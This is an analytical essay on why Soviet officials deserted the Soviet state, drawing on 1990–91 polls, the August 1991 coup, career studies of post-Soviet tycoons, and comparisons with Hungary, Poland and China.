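Most Soviet citizens did not want what Yeltsin's ministers later introduced. *Was the Soviet System Reformable?* (Cohen 2004) reports that two-thirds of those surveyed in late 1990 still favoured socialism. *Little support for capitalism* (Clarke 1991) describes a poll for the Times Mirror group in which 79 per cent of respondents in Russia, 86 per cent in Ukraine and 69 per cent in Lithuania thought the state should control large industrial enterprises. But majorities in all three republics also wanted market mechanisms in the economy.

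Other answers from the same year point the opposite way. The polling service Vox Populi found in April 1991 that almost 46 per cent of respondents favoured private ownership of large enterprises, more than opposed it. Two months later, 59.5 per cent chose some form of socialism as the way out of the crisis and 25.4 per cent rejected it. Renfrey Clarke (1993), in *Declining support for Yeltsin's project*, suggests that many people saw no conflict between private ownership and socialism, partly because the question about private ownership did not distinguish factories owned by their workers from those owned by outsiders. By early 1993, when Russians had seen privatization in practice, support for private ownership of large enterprises had fallen to 20.8 per cent.

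Kullberg's respondents all lived in Moscow, so the fairest comparison is with other Muscovites. People in Moscow were less attached to socialism than the rest of the country, but *Soviet polls reveal changing moods*, an article in *Green Left*, reports a poll in which 48 per cent of them still wanted a socialist society. *Green Left*, which also published Renfrey Clarke's two articles, is an Australian socialist newspaper, and its politics may have influenced its choice of polls. Even so, it is hard to find any poll from 1991 in which the public was as keen on capitalism as Kullberg's 73 respondents.

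On 17 March 1991 Gorbachev asked voters whether to preserve the Soviet Union as a renewed federation of equal sovereign republics, and 76.4 per cent of those who took part said yes. Kotz treats the result as a clear popular mandate that Yeltsin ignored. Only nine of the fifteen republics held the vote, but they contained 93 per cent of the Soviet population.

The wording makes the mandate less clear, because a voter who wanted a strong Moscow and a voter who wanted a nearly independent Ukraine could both say yes to a union of sovereign republics. Ukraine's leaders added their own question on sovereignty that day, and it won even more support there than Gorbachev's. On 1 December, after the failed coup, more than 90 per cent of Ukraine's voters chose independence. The March vote is good evidence that few people in the nine republics wanted the union to disappear that spring, but weak evidence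 of what kind of union they would have fought to keep.

They also did not trust the people who ran it. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported a poll during the August coup in which more than 45 per cent of Russians said they could rely most on the authorities of their republic, while 27 per cent named the central authorities, 6 per cent the army and 1 per cent the KGB. Many Russians therefore supported Yeltsin's government while opposing much of what it was about to do.

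### What republic leaders gained from sovereignty

When Gorbachev took office, ministries in Moscow controlled at least 90 per cent of the Soviet economy. A republic's party chief might have a huge steelworks in his capital but no say over what it made, where its profit went or who ran it.

Declaring sovereignty was a way to change that. Russia's parliament, which had just made Yeltsin its chairman, did so in June 1990 and began to claim union property on Russian territory. Hahn describes what followed as a "creeping revolution from above". The Soviet and Russian governments, both in Moscow, now issued orders to the same banks and enterprises. Russia offered lower taxes to enterprises that moved from Soviet to Russian jurisdiction, so a director who disliked his ministry could leave it and remain in the state sector. Each enterprise that moved strengthened Yeltsin's government and gave the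 next director more reason to follow.

The republics could also withhold revenue from the union government, because most taxes reached the union budget through authorities on their territory. In 1991 Russia and several other republics passed on far less than the union government had expected, and it printed money to cover its spending.

Some invented figures show why this revolt spread. Suppose the republics normally pay the union 100 roubles a year, of which Russia pays 60, and each republic's share of the benefits from union spending matches its share of these normal payments. One army is cheaper than fifteen, so each rouble spent jointly brings the republics benefits worth 1.3 roubles in total. If Russia withholds its 60, it loses benefits worth 60 × 1.3 × 0.6, or 46.8, and gains 13.2 overall. A small republic that withholds its usual 2 loses only about 0.05 in benefits. Yet if every republic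 withholds, together they give up benefits worth 130 to save 100.

In Solnick's bank run, an official may stay loyal as long as he expects his colleagues to. But a republic in this example gains by withholding its taxes whatever the others do, so confidence in the union would not have been enough to make it pay. For decades fear of dismissal had been enough, because Moscow could remove a republic's leader at will. After the elections of 1990, leaders could rely on their own parliaments instead of Moscow. Cohen notes that they were copying Gorbachev, who had moved his own base of power from the party to a new presidency.

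These leaders gained control of property more than ownership of it. The president of an independent republic could decide who would receive the oilfields, and nobody in Moscow could remove him. That power would have appealed to the officials Voslensky described, who valued command above goods. A union minister lost his office when the union disappeared, which was a disaster for him unless he could turn his ministry into a company in time. Sovereignty therefore divided the elite by which government employed them, and many on the losing side wanted markets as much as anyone.

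### Did nationalism force their hand?

The political scientist Mark Beissinger offers a different explanation in *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* (2002). He collected records of thousands of demonstrations across the country and traced how protest spread. Nationalists in one republic were emboldened by those in another and copied their methods, so success in the Baltic republics led people to consider independence in places where few had done so before. If he is right, republic leaders were responding to public pressure, and some became nationalists only to stay in office.

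Cohen replies that outside the Baltic republics and parts of the Caucasus, party bosses led most of the national movements themselves. Leonid Kravchuk, who became Ukraine's president, had been a senior official of its Communist Party. One Central Asian or Azerbaijani leader announced that he had always secretly been a Muslim and an anti-communist. Cohen's best evidence comes from the August coup. When the plotters in Moscow threatened to take back control of the republics, several supposedly sovereign leaders telephoned them to negotiate a place in the new order.

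The telephone calls show that these leaders were not committed nationalists, but Beissinger's argument holds even so. An opportunist who declares independence because he has seen crowds bring down his neighbour is still acting under pressure from crowds. Party bosses could also see how unpopular the Communist Party had become. By early 1991, according to The New York Review of Books, voters in several republics and a number of cities had already elected non-communist or anti-communist governments, and approval of the Party had fallen to single figures.

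Each explanation fits some republics better than others. The property argument isn't needed to explain Lithuania's independence movement, because its leaders came from outside the party apparatus and risked Soviet tanks in January 1991. In Central Asia there was little nationalist protest for independence, and the leaders accepted it only after Russia had made the union unworkable. Ukraine had both a strong national movement and an old elite that wanted control of its own industry. Russia is the hardest case for Beissinger's argument, because it was the centre of the empire and its people had no foreign rule to throw off. The decisive push there came from Yeltsin's government.

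### The coup of August 1991

For three days in August 1991, officials had to decide whether to defend the Soviet state. On 18 August, two days before several republics were due to sign a treaty giving them most of the union's powers, senior members of Gorbachev's government detained him and his family at his house in Crimea. State television reported that he was ill. The vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB led the coup, according to Teaching American History's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991*.

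**Those who gave the orders.** The plotters formed an emergency committee of eight: the three leaders, the prime minister, the interior minister, a senior official of the defence industry, the head of an association of state enterprises and the chairman of a farmers' union. All of them either held posts that depended on the Soviet Union or represented industries funded from its budget, and the treaty would have left them with little to run. Hahn argues that the coup came when it did because moderates on both sides seemed close to a settlement.

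Bayramov's *Transformation of the Soviet Top-Elite in Its Last Decade (1981-1991)* (2005) attributes both the coup and the turn to Yeltsin to officials' fear that Gorbachev could no longer protect their positions. Some tried to restore the old system and others looked to the market. This makes the hardliners less of a problem for the argument that officials abandoned the Soviet state to gain property, since those who stood to lose by abandoning it had good reason to fight for it. But self-interest does not explain all of the hardliners. Belief explains the choice of Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a retired chief of the general staff, better than anything he stood to gain. He cut short his holiday to help the plotters and killed himself when they failed. Mandelbaum's *Coup de Grace* describes him as a man who had devoted his life to institutions that were already in decay.

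In its appeal to the public, the committee said it would support private enterprise, and it did not promise to reverse the economic changes. An official with a stake in a bank or cooperative might well have doubted the committee's word, but he could not be sure that he would lose his property if the plotters won.

During the August 1991 coup, the army sent tanks into Moscow as ordered, and the Central Committee's secretariat told local party committees to help the plotters. Many regional leaders expressed support or said nothing until they could see who would win. Kotz and Weir take the plotters' isolation as a sign that the elite had already gone over to capitalism. Silence is weak evidence for that, because an official who believed in the old system but thought the plotters incompetent would also have kept quiet, as would members of the passive elite that Simon Clarke describes.

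If property had decided people's choices, those with business interests should have opposed the coup sooner than colleagues without them. There is some sign of this outside the government, where traders from one of Moscow's new commodity exchanges marched to Yeltsin's headquarters with an enormous Russian flag. But most of these traders were not former members of the elite, and nobody seems to have checked whether officials with business interests opposed the coup sooner than other officials.

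*Defection* is an official's refusal to obey or defend the regime, including by taking its assets or joining its rivals. Few of the defections during the August 1991 coup attempt involved assets. The plotters had overwhelming force in central Moscow, but they did not arrest Yeltsin, who was organising resistance in the Russian parliament building while a large crowd surrounded it. Officers of Alpha, a KGB commando unit, did not storm the building, and later said that doing so would have caused a massacre. Air force commander Yevgeny Shaposhnikov urged the defence minister to withdraw, and a few tank crews joined Yeltsin. Three young men died in a clash with an armoured column near the building on the night of 20 August, and the next morning the defence minister ordered his troops out of the city.

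The officers gave these reasons after the coup had failed, when it looked better to have refused on principle than to have waited to see who would win. But they had good reason to fear bloodshed. Soldiers had killed civilians in Tbilisi in 1989 and in Vilnius in January 1991, and both times the politicians had let the army take the blame. Mandelbaum adds that the army had been weakened well before August. It had withdrawn from Afghanistan without winning after nine years and 15,000 deaths, and the revolutions in Eastern Europe had taken away its main task.

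Fear of bloodshed and the expectation of defeat are difficult to separate, because each strengthened the other. Suppose that ending up on the winning side is worth 10 to an officer and ending up on the losing side is worth nothing. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, obeying is worth 10p and refusing 10(1 − p), so he obeys when p is above 0.5. If obeying means firing on a crowd, and the remorse or later blame lowers its value to 10p − 4, he obeys only when p is above 0.7. An officer who puts the coup's chances at 0.6 would therefore attack an empty building but not one with a crowd outside. When he hesitates, other officers lower their estimates of p.

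There is little sign that the prospect of gaining property influenced the military commanders, who were rewarded with promotions. Shaposhnikov became Soviet defence minister within days of the coup's failure. Pavel Grachev, the commander of the airborne troops, had sent his men into Moscow and then kept in touch with Yeltsin's side. He became Shaposhnikov's first deputy. An officer could expect such a reward only if the coup failed, so even an ambitious one would have tried to guess the outcome before choosing a side.

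### Why nobody defended the union in December

The coup ruined the institutions that had tried to save the union. The party apparatus, the KGB, the defence ministry, the military industries and the state administration had all taken part. Dunlop argues in *The August 1991 Coup and Its Impact on Soviet Politics* that this is why none of them could hold the country together in December. Yeltsin suspended the Communist Party and took over the union's banks and natural resources on Russian territory. Other republics took over the union assets within their borders. Gorbachev's former allies left him one after another, "reading the signs", as Siegelbaum puts it in *The End of the Soviet Union*.

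On 8 December Yeltsin, Kravchuk and the leader of Belarus met in secret in the Belovezh forest, near the Polish border. They declared that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist and that a Commonwealth of Independent States would replace it. They told Shaposhnikov first and assured him that he would still command the armed forces. Cohen takes their secrecy, and their fear that Gorbachev would have them arrested, as signs of a second coup.

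Four days later Russia's parliament approved the agreement by 188 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, after about an hour's discussion. Nearly a third of its members stayed away. Many of the deputies were communists who had supported the August coup to save the union. Cohen gives several reasons for their behaviour. Some hated Gorbachev so much that they were glad to see his office abolished. Others believed that the Commonwealth would be the union under a new name, as did 66 per cent of Russians in a survey at the time. Communists also feared repression, since the new government had banned their party and blamed it for the coup. The generals had lost patience with Gorbachev, and only Yeltsin could now guarantee their pay.

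None of these reasons involves property, but Cohen thinks property explains why the managers and officials who ran the economy kept quiet. They were busy taking state assets and had no interest in defending the state that owned them. They also clearly preferred Yeltsin to Gorbachev. Gorbachev wanted gradual, partial privatization and said he did not want property that whole generations had created to fall into the hands of thieves. Yeltsin had told regional leaders to take as much sovereignty as they could swallow, and his own seizures of union property suggested he would let others keep what they took.

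Cohen nevertheless thinks the main cause of the break-up was Yeltsin's will to power, and calls the elite's pursuit of property the "crucial enabling factor". He argues that the republics' leaders had never defied Moscow to the point of leaving until Yeltsin did, and that they had given in during the August coup. He probably overstates Yeltsin's role, because the Baltic republics had declared independence or begun to restore it before Russia claimed sovereignty. But his distinction exposes a gap in Kotz and Weir's account. The desire for property gave officials a reason to prefer Yeltsin to Gorbachev and made them unwilling to defend the union, but it gave them no reason to want fifteen countries instead of one. Gazprom, for example, lost its pipelines in the other republics when the union ended.

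## Who became rich: the career records of the new owners

If officials abandoned the Soviet state to gain property, many of them should have ended up with some. Several researchers have traced the earlier careers of the people who owned or ran the big companies after 1991. Depending on the study, between 19 and 61 per cent had been officials.

### How many of the rich had been officials

The highest figure comes from Olga Kryshtanovskaya and the political scientist Stephen White. Lazarev reports that they found that 61 per cent of Russia's business leaders and 82 per cent of its regional leaders in 1994 had held nomenklatura posts. Hughes, in *Sub-National Elites and Post-Communist Transformation in Russia*, describes the business and administrative elites of seven Russian regions as "interlocking".

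In *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia*, Braguinsky (2009) followed the careers of 296 tycoons. He began with 176 people who appeared in rankings of Russia's leading businessmen between 1995 and 1999, then added 120 partners and hidden owners, some of whose roles became known only later. Sixty were red directors, who before the end of 1991 were already running the business that later made them prominent. Another 58 had been politicians or officials, such as ministers, Central Committee staff and managers of the State Bank. A further 14 were relatives or long-time colleagues of these people. Braguinsky calls all 132 "insiders". They make up 45 per cent of his sample, although his summary gives 43.

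Marandici covered all fifteen former republics and a later period, using a dataset of 218 of the richest people between 2012 and 2015. He took the names from *Forbes* for Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, and from national magazines and local experts elsewhere. He could establish the Soviet-era background of 199 people, and 38 of them, or 19 per cent, had held a high party or state post. The share was zero in Estonia, Lithuania and Belarus, 31 per cent in Kazakhstan, 33 per cent in Latvia, 37 per cent in Azerbaijan and 64 per cent in Turkmenistan. For many of the smaller countries he had only about ten names, so one person could change the national share by about ten percentage points.

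In a later count cited by Snegovaya, Kryshtanovskaya found that 41 per cent of Russia's major entrepreneurs in 2001 had worked in the Soviet power structure.

| People studied | Period | Who counts as a former official | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian business leaders | 1994 | Holders of nomenklatura posts | 61% |
| Leading Russian tycoons | 1995–99 | Officials, red directors, and their relatives and colleagues | 45% |
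| Major Russian entrepreneurs | 2001 | People who had worked in the Soviet power structure | 41% |
| The richest people in 15 republics | 2012–15 | High party and state officials only | 19% |

### Why the counts disagree

Red directors account for much of the difference. If Braguinsky had counted only the 58 politicians and officials, his share would have been 20 per cent, almost the same as Marandici's. The match is partly luck, because the two samples cover different countries and are more than a decade apart, but it shows how much the share depends on whether red directors are counted. Leaving them out makes sense when asking whether the party's political officials enriched themselves, but not when asking whether people turned control into ownership.

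It is less clear how the studies classify Komsomol officials. Lazarev cites an estimate that 42 per cent of businessmen in 1994 were people from the early stages of a Komsomol career or professionals who had never wanted one, and that 61 per cent had a nomenklatura past. The two shares total more than 100 per cent, so at least a few young Komsomol officials must be in both groups. Braguinsky's list of insider posts does not mention the Komsomol, and Marandici counts only high posts in the party and state. Someone like Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who started out with a Komsomol youth centre, could therefore be a former official in one study and an outsider in another.

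Marandici also recorded only one career for each person. The metals magnate Alisher Usmanov had been both a member of the nomenklatura and an underground trader, and Marandici counted him as a trader. Such decisions slightly lower the share of officials.

Counting individuals' careers also leaves out their families. Oleg Voronin, Moldova's richest man until 2010, held no high post himself, but he founded an import cooperative in the late 1980s while his father was a senior official and soon to be the republic's last Soviet interior minister. Of the 103 tycoons for whom Braguinsky found information on parents, 32 per cent came from nomenklatura families. Kryshtanovskaya, in figures that Snegovaya cites, found that up to 61 per cent of new entrepreneurs had once worked for the Soviet state, and that more than half of the others came from nomenklatura families. These family ties do not prove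 that parents arranged their children's fortunes. But Trotsky expected officials to want to provide for their children, and a count based only on the new owners' careers would miss officials who did so.

A list from 2015 undercounts the officials who gained in the 1990s because they were older than the other new owners. In 1995 Braguinsky's insiders were 48 on average and his outsiders 38. By 2015 the typical insider would have been 68, and many had died, retired or lost their businesses. Among Braguinsky's tycoons, older people and red directors were less likely than others to keep their position until the end of 2006.

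A higher cut-off for wealth could also change the result, though perhaps not among the very rich. Between 2003 and 2006, the insiders in Braguinsky's sample who still had their businesses were worth about as much on average as the outsiders. The more serious problem is that all these samples leave out owners with smaller fortunes, such as a director who took over a provincial meat factory, and there were far more such people than tycoons.

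### What 19 per cent means

Marandici considers 19 per cent low and concludes that former high officials did not take over the post-Soviet economies. Most of the rich had never been high officials. But Voslensky estimated that the nomenklatura had 750,000 members, about a quarter of one per cent of the Soviet population. If they supplied 19 per cent of the richest people, their share of that group was about 75 times their share of the population. The ratio would be much smaller in a comparison with educated adults, which would be fairer because almost everyone in Marandici's sample had a degree.

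An official still had very little chance of reaching the top, as only 38 out of 750,000 did, or about one in 20,000. If officials gave up the system in the hope of becoming billionaires, nearly all of them were disappointed. A smaller gain, such as a share in a local factory or a well-paid job in a bank, was far more realistic.

Marandici also used regressions to compare rich people of similar age, education, ethnicity and region. Former officials were richer than the others, and wealth was linked even more strongly to political influence after 1991. Because everyone in his data was already rich, the regressions don't show whether officials were more likely to become rich.

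By his count, 81 per cent of the former officials held public office or worked as politicians after 1991, compared with 49 per cent of the others. A third had been president, prime minister or speaker of parliament, or belonged to a president's family. In Central Asia, old officials took control of the new states and then acquired the main assets. In Turkmenistan, where their share was highest, they grew rich because they kept power after leaving the Soviet Union rather than giving it up in exchange for property.

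In Russia too, the old elite lasted longer in politics than on the rich lists. Snegovaya and Kirill Petrov examined the top hundred members of Vladimir Putin's political elite between 2010 and 2020. About 60 per cent had begun their careers in the nomenklatura or had parents in it. Because that figure includes parents, it is not directly comparable with Marandici's 19 per cent. Even so, it fits Voslensky's description of officials who cared more about giving orders than about money.

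### Hungary and Poland

Around the end of the 1980s, the sociologists Elemér Hankiss in Hungary and Jadwiga Staniszkis in Poland were among the first to describe officials moving state property to themselves or their children. Staniszkis called this "political capitalism". An official could use his post to drive down the price of an asset, then buy it when few others had the money to compete.

Borocz and Rona-Tas (1995), in *Small leap forward*, used a 1993 survey of the people who ran the largest companies in Hungary, Poland and Russia. Former party functionaries, together with party members who had held top state posts, made up about a third of these managers in Hungary and Poland and a much larger share in Russia. They were rarest in companies that had been private from the start. The sociologists Iván and Szonja Szelényi, whom Marandici cites, put the nomenklatura's share of the economic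 elite at 35 per cent in Hungary, 51 per cent in Poland and 49 per cent in Russia. The two studies probably counted different people, since Poland is well behind Russia in the first and about level with it in the second.

Most of the managers in the survey had been managers before, and many had moved up from second-rank jobs. Functionaries had also moved into company management under Soviet rule. In Russia, 18 per cent of company heads in 1988 had worked in the party or state bureaucracy five years earlier, so some of the functionaries whom Borocz and Rona-Tas found in 1993 may have followed an ordinary Soviet career. The survey left out owners who did not run their own companies, so it is better evidence of who kept control than of who gained property.

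Szelényi (2010) returned to the question in *The New Grand Bourgeoisie under Post-Communism*, when the fortunes were easier to see, and concluded that very few high political officials in Central Europe, if any, had joined the very rich. Technical experts and managers from the middle and upper ranks did much better. Sándor Csányi, for example, worked at Hungary's finance ministry until 1983 and became head of the state savings bank in 1992. Other Hungarian banks looked for a Western buyer when the government privatized them, but Csányi put his on the stock market, and by 2008 he was worth about a billion dollars. In Poland, Michal Solowow started a construction company in the mid-1980s with 10,000 dollars. Szelényi examined only the ten richest people in the region and warns that such lists are unreliable, but a larger study by Sałach and Brzeziński, which Marandici cites, supports his conclusion.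 It found that political connections did not make rich Poles richer between 2002 and 2018, and that those with past ties to the party or secret police had less money than the others.

Foreign investment explains part of the contrast with Russia. Central European governments more often sold companies by competitive bidding, in which a multinational could outbid the local manager. Szelényi adds that Staniszkis and Hankiss may have helped prevent the outcome they predicted by alerting the public to what officials were doing. Communist-era officials also had less influence over the sales because they had lost more of their political power. According to Snegovaya, former Communist Party members made up 30 per cent of Poland's political elite in 1993 and 80 to 90 per cent of Russia's.

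Hungary and Poland fit the property argument poorly. Their communist leaders negotiated their way out of power in 1989, before the Soviet elite gave up theirs, and few of them became rich. A communist regime could therefore fall without its officials making large gains. Officials may still have yielded because they hoped for such gains. Hankiss and Staniszkis saw some of them trying to make them, and a list of billionaires would not include those who tried and failed.

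### Could officials have turned themselves into businessmen?

Marandici doubts that high officials could have planned or carried out a move into business. His objections concern foresight, risk, skills and age.

Marandici doubts that officials foresaw the collapse, and he also points out that the elite was divided. Reformers saw underground traders as future capitalists, while hardliners saw them as a corrupting influence, so he asks how the new rich could have had ties to both. But a businessman only needed protection from someone in power, and the reformers could provide it. An official could also profit from a Komsomol centre or a factory lease while he kept his post, without foreseeing the collapse. Marandici's objections are strong against the claim that officials made a deliberate plan, but weak against Solnick's account of a rush.

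Private business was dangerous, and some officials had to choose between it and their official careers. Khodorkovsky has said that once his business had grown, a senior official told him to decide whether he was a businessman or a Communist official. But the danger was greater for people without friends in office. Braguinsky quotes the writer Arkady Vaksberg as saying that dealers who tried to work without the ruling elite "usually got it in the neck". Because business was risky, officials could sell protection, which gave them an income from private trade before they owned anything themselves.

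Marandici cites research by Ivlevs and colleagues, who found that people with a talent for business were less likely to join the Communist Party. That may explain why officials founded few new companies. Such talent matters less for someone who already ran an existing company. Four-fifths of Braguinsky's red directors worked in the field they had studied, such as oil engineering, compared with a fifth of the outsiders. Almost half of the outsiders made their first fortunes in finance, where they set up their own banks and investment companies. Insiders in finance often kept running state banks they had controlled in Soviet times. An official who lacked the skills could take a partner who had them.

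The people in Marandici's sample averaged only about 30 years old in 1991, and nobody in it born after 1970 had a nomenklatura past. Kryshtanovskaya's theory that senior officials worked through young people from the Komsomol would explain this, but Marandici replies that the officials did not own the assets and so could not have given them to others to manage. However, his sample includes only people who were still rich in 2015. Braguinsky's insiders were older, averaging about 44 when the Soviet Union broke up, a plausible age for someone in a high post.

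Marandici thinks these objections together disprove the idea that high officials turned political influence into private wealth. But his own data count against that conclusion, since 38 of the people in his sample had been high officials. The objections do help explain why there were not more.

### Later wealth as evidence of earlier motives

None of these counts can show what officials wanted in 1989. Suppose that 1,000 officials had access to valuable assets that year, and that 200 of them already wanted to own property. If getting rich depends only on access, and one in ten succeeds, 100 officials become rich, and a fifth of them had wanted property, the same proportion as among all 1,000. If wanting property doubles an official's chances, 40 of the 200 become rich, along with 80 of the other 800, so a third of the newly rich had wanted property. In both cases, a researcher who collects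 career records would find a large group of rich former officials but could not tell which of them had wanted property in 1989.

Braguinsky writes that a large part of the nomenklatura sided with Yeltsin in August 1991, and that these opportunists then became the first source of tycoons. This claim goes beyond his evidence, which includes each person's career, age and education but not what he did during the coup. Testing it would require comparing officials who backed Yeltsin with colleagues in similar posts who backed the plotters or waited.

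Who got rich also depended too heavily on events after 1991 for Soviet officials to have planned it. Braguinsky identified 78 tycoons who had actively supported Yeltsin's re-election in 1996 or were close to someone who had. Experts rated their influence on business and politics that year about 23 per cent higher than that of other tycoons. A Soviet-era post made no clear difference to the ratings. Yeltsin rewarded his supporters with state assets and appointments. No official in 1989 could have known that he would need to back the right candidate seven years later.

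The outsiders' careers give some support to Simon Clarke's view that the first capitalists were people the old system had failed to promote. About 23 per cent of Braguinsky's outsiders were Jewish, compared with 2 per cent of his insiders. He attributes the difference to discrimination, which had kept Jews out of official careers and often out of the best colleges. People in that position had less to lose by going into business. Their motives are easier to infer than a minister's, but they were not responsible for defending the regime.

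### How secure the property proved

By the end of 2006, 158 of Braguinsky's 296 tycoons had lost control of their businesses, although property was supposed to outlast a change of government. In 28 cases the tycoon had died or retired, or there was no clear sign of force. The government, rivals or business partners had pushed out the other 130, or about 5 per cent of tycoons a year. Forty-five of them also suffered arrest, forced emigration, an assassination attempt or some other punishment.

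A Soviet career gave little protection under Yeltsin. Insiders made up 63 per cent of the owners who lost their businesses, and they often lost them to outsiders with better connections to the president. After Putin took office in 2000, the government initiated most of the seizures. Braguinsky estimates that an insider's risk of losing his business hardly changed, at 37 per cent over the Yeltsin years in his study and 35 per cent over the Putin years. An outsider's risk rose from 17 to 33 per cent. Owners were also punished in about a fifth of the losses under Yeltsin and more than half of those under Putin, including every case in which a Jewish tycoon lost his business under Putin.

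These figures somewhat exaggerate how insecure property was, because Braguinsky treats the managers of state companies as owners. For instance, he counts the managers Putin replaced at Gazprom as expropriated, though they mainly lost their jobs.

The risk of losing property was high enough to change an official's calculation. In the example based on Lazarev's model, an official chose property worth 150 over 30 years instead of a post worth 120 over 12. If he has a 5 per cent chance of losing the property at the start of each year, its expected total falls to about 75, and the post becomes the better choice. But by 1990 posts were not secure either. If he has a one-in-five chance of losing his post each year, he can expect only about 37 from it, and even insecure property is worth more. Officials could therefore have a strong incentive to leave their posts for property even if they had no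 confidence in property rights. Many owners clearly lacked that confidence. Marandici cites an estimate that by 2015 rich Russians held three times as much wealth offshore as the country had in official foreign reserves.

Central European fortunes were safer than Russian ones. Szelényi found that only one of the region's ten richest people, a Romanian oil magnate whom the police briefly detained, had been in serious trouble with the law. In Russia, Khodorkovsky had gone to prison and Boris Berezovsky, another leading tycoon of the Yeltsin years, had fled to England. Szelényi describes the Russian rich as people who received their wealth from Yeltsin's circle and could lose it if Putin doubted their loyalty.

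Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested that loyalty. Oleg Tinkov, a self-made banker living abroad, opposed the war, gave up his Russian citizenship and had to sell his assets at a discount. Most other rich Russians kept quiet, although Western sanctions were costing them money. Keeping quiet did not protect every owner. In February 2024 a court gave the state a large ferroalloy plant in Chelyabinsk after prosecutors argued that regional officials had privatized it in the 1990s without federal approval. In July 2025 another court confiscated the gold company of Konstantin Strukov, a senior member of Chelyabinsk's regional parliament, whom prosecutors accused of using his office to acquire assets. A Russian fortune now depended on the goodwill of the people in power, as a nomenklatura post had, though its owner could move some of it abroad.

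## China: similar reforms without a collapse of control

Chinese officials had much the same chance to get rich as Soviet ones. From the late 1970s, China's leaders gave them wide control over firms and local revenue, and many grew rich. Yet they did not abandon the Communist Party, which still governs China. This suggests that the chance to get rich is not enough by itself to make officials desert a communist regime.

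### What Beijing gave local officials

Deng Xiaoping, who won control of the party in 1978, two years after Mao Zedong's death, often let local officials experiment and then approved what worked. Peasant households could contract to deliver a quota of grain and sell the rest. Padgett's *The Politics of Communist Economic Reform* (2012) describes the fiscal reform that followed as a similar bargain on a larger scale. Each province agreed with the finance ministry how much revenue it would send to Beijing, and kept the rest. Jiangsu and Sichuan tried this in 1977 and 1978, and the government extended it to the whole country in 1980.

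Suppose a province collects 100 million yuan and owes Beijing a fixed 40 million. If its officials help local firms grow until it collects 150 million, it keeps 110 million instead of 60 million. Under the old rules, the extra 50 million would in theory have gone to Beijing, which would have decided how much to send back. The new contracts gave local governments a strong reason to start firms and run them well.

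Many goods also had two prices. The historian Tooze explains in *How China Avoided Soviet-Style Collapse* that firms delivered part of their output to state agencies at a fixed price and sold another part at the market price. Anyone who could move goods from one channel to the other could profit, just as a Soviet director could by selling steel through a cooperative.

### Income that came with the post

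Many of the new rural firms belonged to township and village governments. Solnick calls these firms hybrids because they combined features of public and private organisations, and he describes the officials' position as "quasi-ownership". Organisations held the property rights, so no official could sell the firm or leave it to his children.

A local official could still profit greatly from the firm. He could find it supplies, ease its trade with other regions and influence its taxes, none of which a private businessman could do. He also collected more than an official who only governed. According to Padgett, local officials became entrepreneurs or took kickbacks, mostly for their organisations but sometimes for themselves. If an official had resigned and somehow taken the firm with him, he would have lost the powers that made it profitable.

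All four of these differences favoured loyalty under the inequality used for the Komsomol, in which an official stays loyal if qV > A − P. A Chinese official's post (V) was worth more because it brought him income from business, and the asset (A) was worth less to him outside his post. On Solnick's account, the expected penalty (P) was also higher, and officials had less reason to doubt that the regime would survive (q).

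The table starts with the Soviet official from the earlier example, who faced weak punishment, and changes his situation step by step. The numbers are again invented.

| Situation | V | A | P | Loyal while q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet official, weak punishment | 12 | 10 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Stronger punishment only | 12 | 10 | 6 | 0.33 |
| More valuable post only | 16 | 10 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Asset worth less outside the post only | 12 | 7 | 1 | 0.50 |
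| More valuable post and less valuable asset | 16 | 7 | 1 | 0.38 |
| All three changes | 16 | 7 | 6 | 0.06 |

With these numbers, improving the post and reducing the asset's value together have almost as much effect as raising the expected penalty sixfold. A regime could therefore keep its officials even if it seldom caught the dishonest ones.

However, business income ties an official to the regime only if he would lose that income by leaving. The heads of the Komsomol's most successful businesses had little reason to stay in the Komsomol once it could no longer offer them tax exemptions.

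### How much did discipline matter?

Solnick argues that Beijing could still monitor its officials and kept its reputation for punishing them. In one of his examples, before a Central Committee meeting in November 1993, the leadership moved or retired a significant number of provincial party secretaries and governors, including the party secretary of Jiangsu, the richest province. An official who expects to move has less time to build a local following, and his successor may find out what he took.

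*Beware of How you Walk on a Rocky Path* (Zuenko and Savchenko, 2024) traces the rules on rotation and retirement to Deng's wish to overcome the damage of the Cultural Revolution, in which Mao had turned young radicals against the party's own officials. *Career Trajectories of Regional Officials* (Remington, Yakovlev and colleagues, 2020) describes a trade-off for the leader between rotating officials regularly and building a stable base of loyalists in the regions.

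But Gorbachev replaced provincial leaders about as freely as the Chinese did. By Padgett's count, 19 of China's 29 provincial secretaries (66 per cent) lost their posts in 1977 and 1978, and Gorbachev had replaced 108 of 150 provincial first secretaries (72 per cent) by August 1987. Dismissals did not keep his officials in line, so they alone cannot explain the difference. A dismissal deters other officials only if they believe that obedience would have saved the man who lost his post. If it makes them expect to lose their own posts anyway, it lowers V and makes them less loyal. Padgett adds that Gorbachev chose the provincial secretaries but they chose their own subordinates, and the members of these local circles protected one another.

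Tax payments are better evidence for Solnick's argument because they show what officials did. Beijing's share of tax revenue rose in the early 1980s and settled at about 30 per cent, adjusted for borrowing, after 1987. Local governments tried various ways to pay less but kept paying. In 1991, by contrast, several Soviet republics held back much of what they owed. Part of the reason may be that under China's fiscal contracts, a province that paid the agreed sum could keep the rest, so it had less to gain by cheating.

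Beijing's position was also less secure than Solnick's contrast implies. Zuenko and Savchenko write that decentralisation left the centre too short of money to impose its will on the richest regions or support the poorest, and that the leadership began taking powers back in the early 1990s. Solnick cites a November 1993 *Economist* article titled "Can the Centre Hold?"

The events of 1989 probably did more to convince officials that the regime would last. That spring protesters filled Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and in June Deng sent in the army. Zhao Ziyang, the party leader who had tried to arrange a compromise with the students, spent the rest of his life under house arrest. Officials could see that the leadership would use force to stay in power, and that even the head of the party could not safely side with its opponents. By 1991 Soviet officials had much less reason to believe either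 about their own regime. The crackdown did not punish theft, though, so a corrupt township official in China would have learned little from it about his own risk of arrest.

### The smaller weight of heavy industry

Solnick acknowledges that China was much poorer and more rural than the Soviet Union, and that heavy industry made up a far smaller part of its economy. Beijing could keep its steelworks under central control while new firms grew up around them. According to Padgett, the government used provincial profits to subsidize its large, inefficient plants, and workers gradually left for better-paid jobs. Local officials could therefore gain without many people in the old industries losing much. This would have been harder for the Soviet government, because the industries it needed to protect made up much more of the economy.

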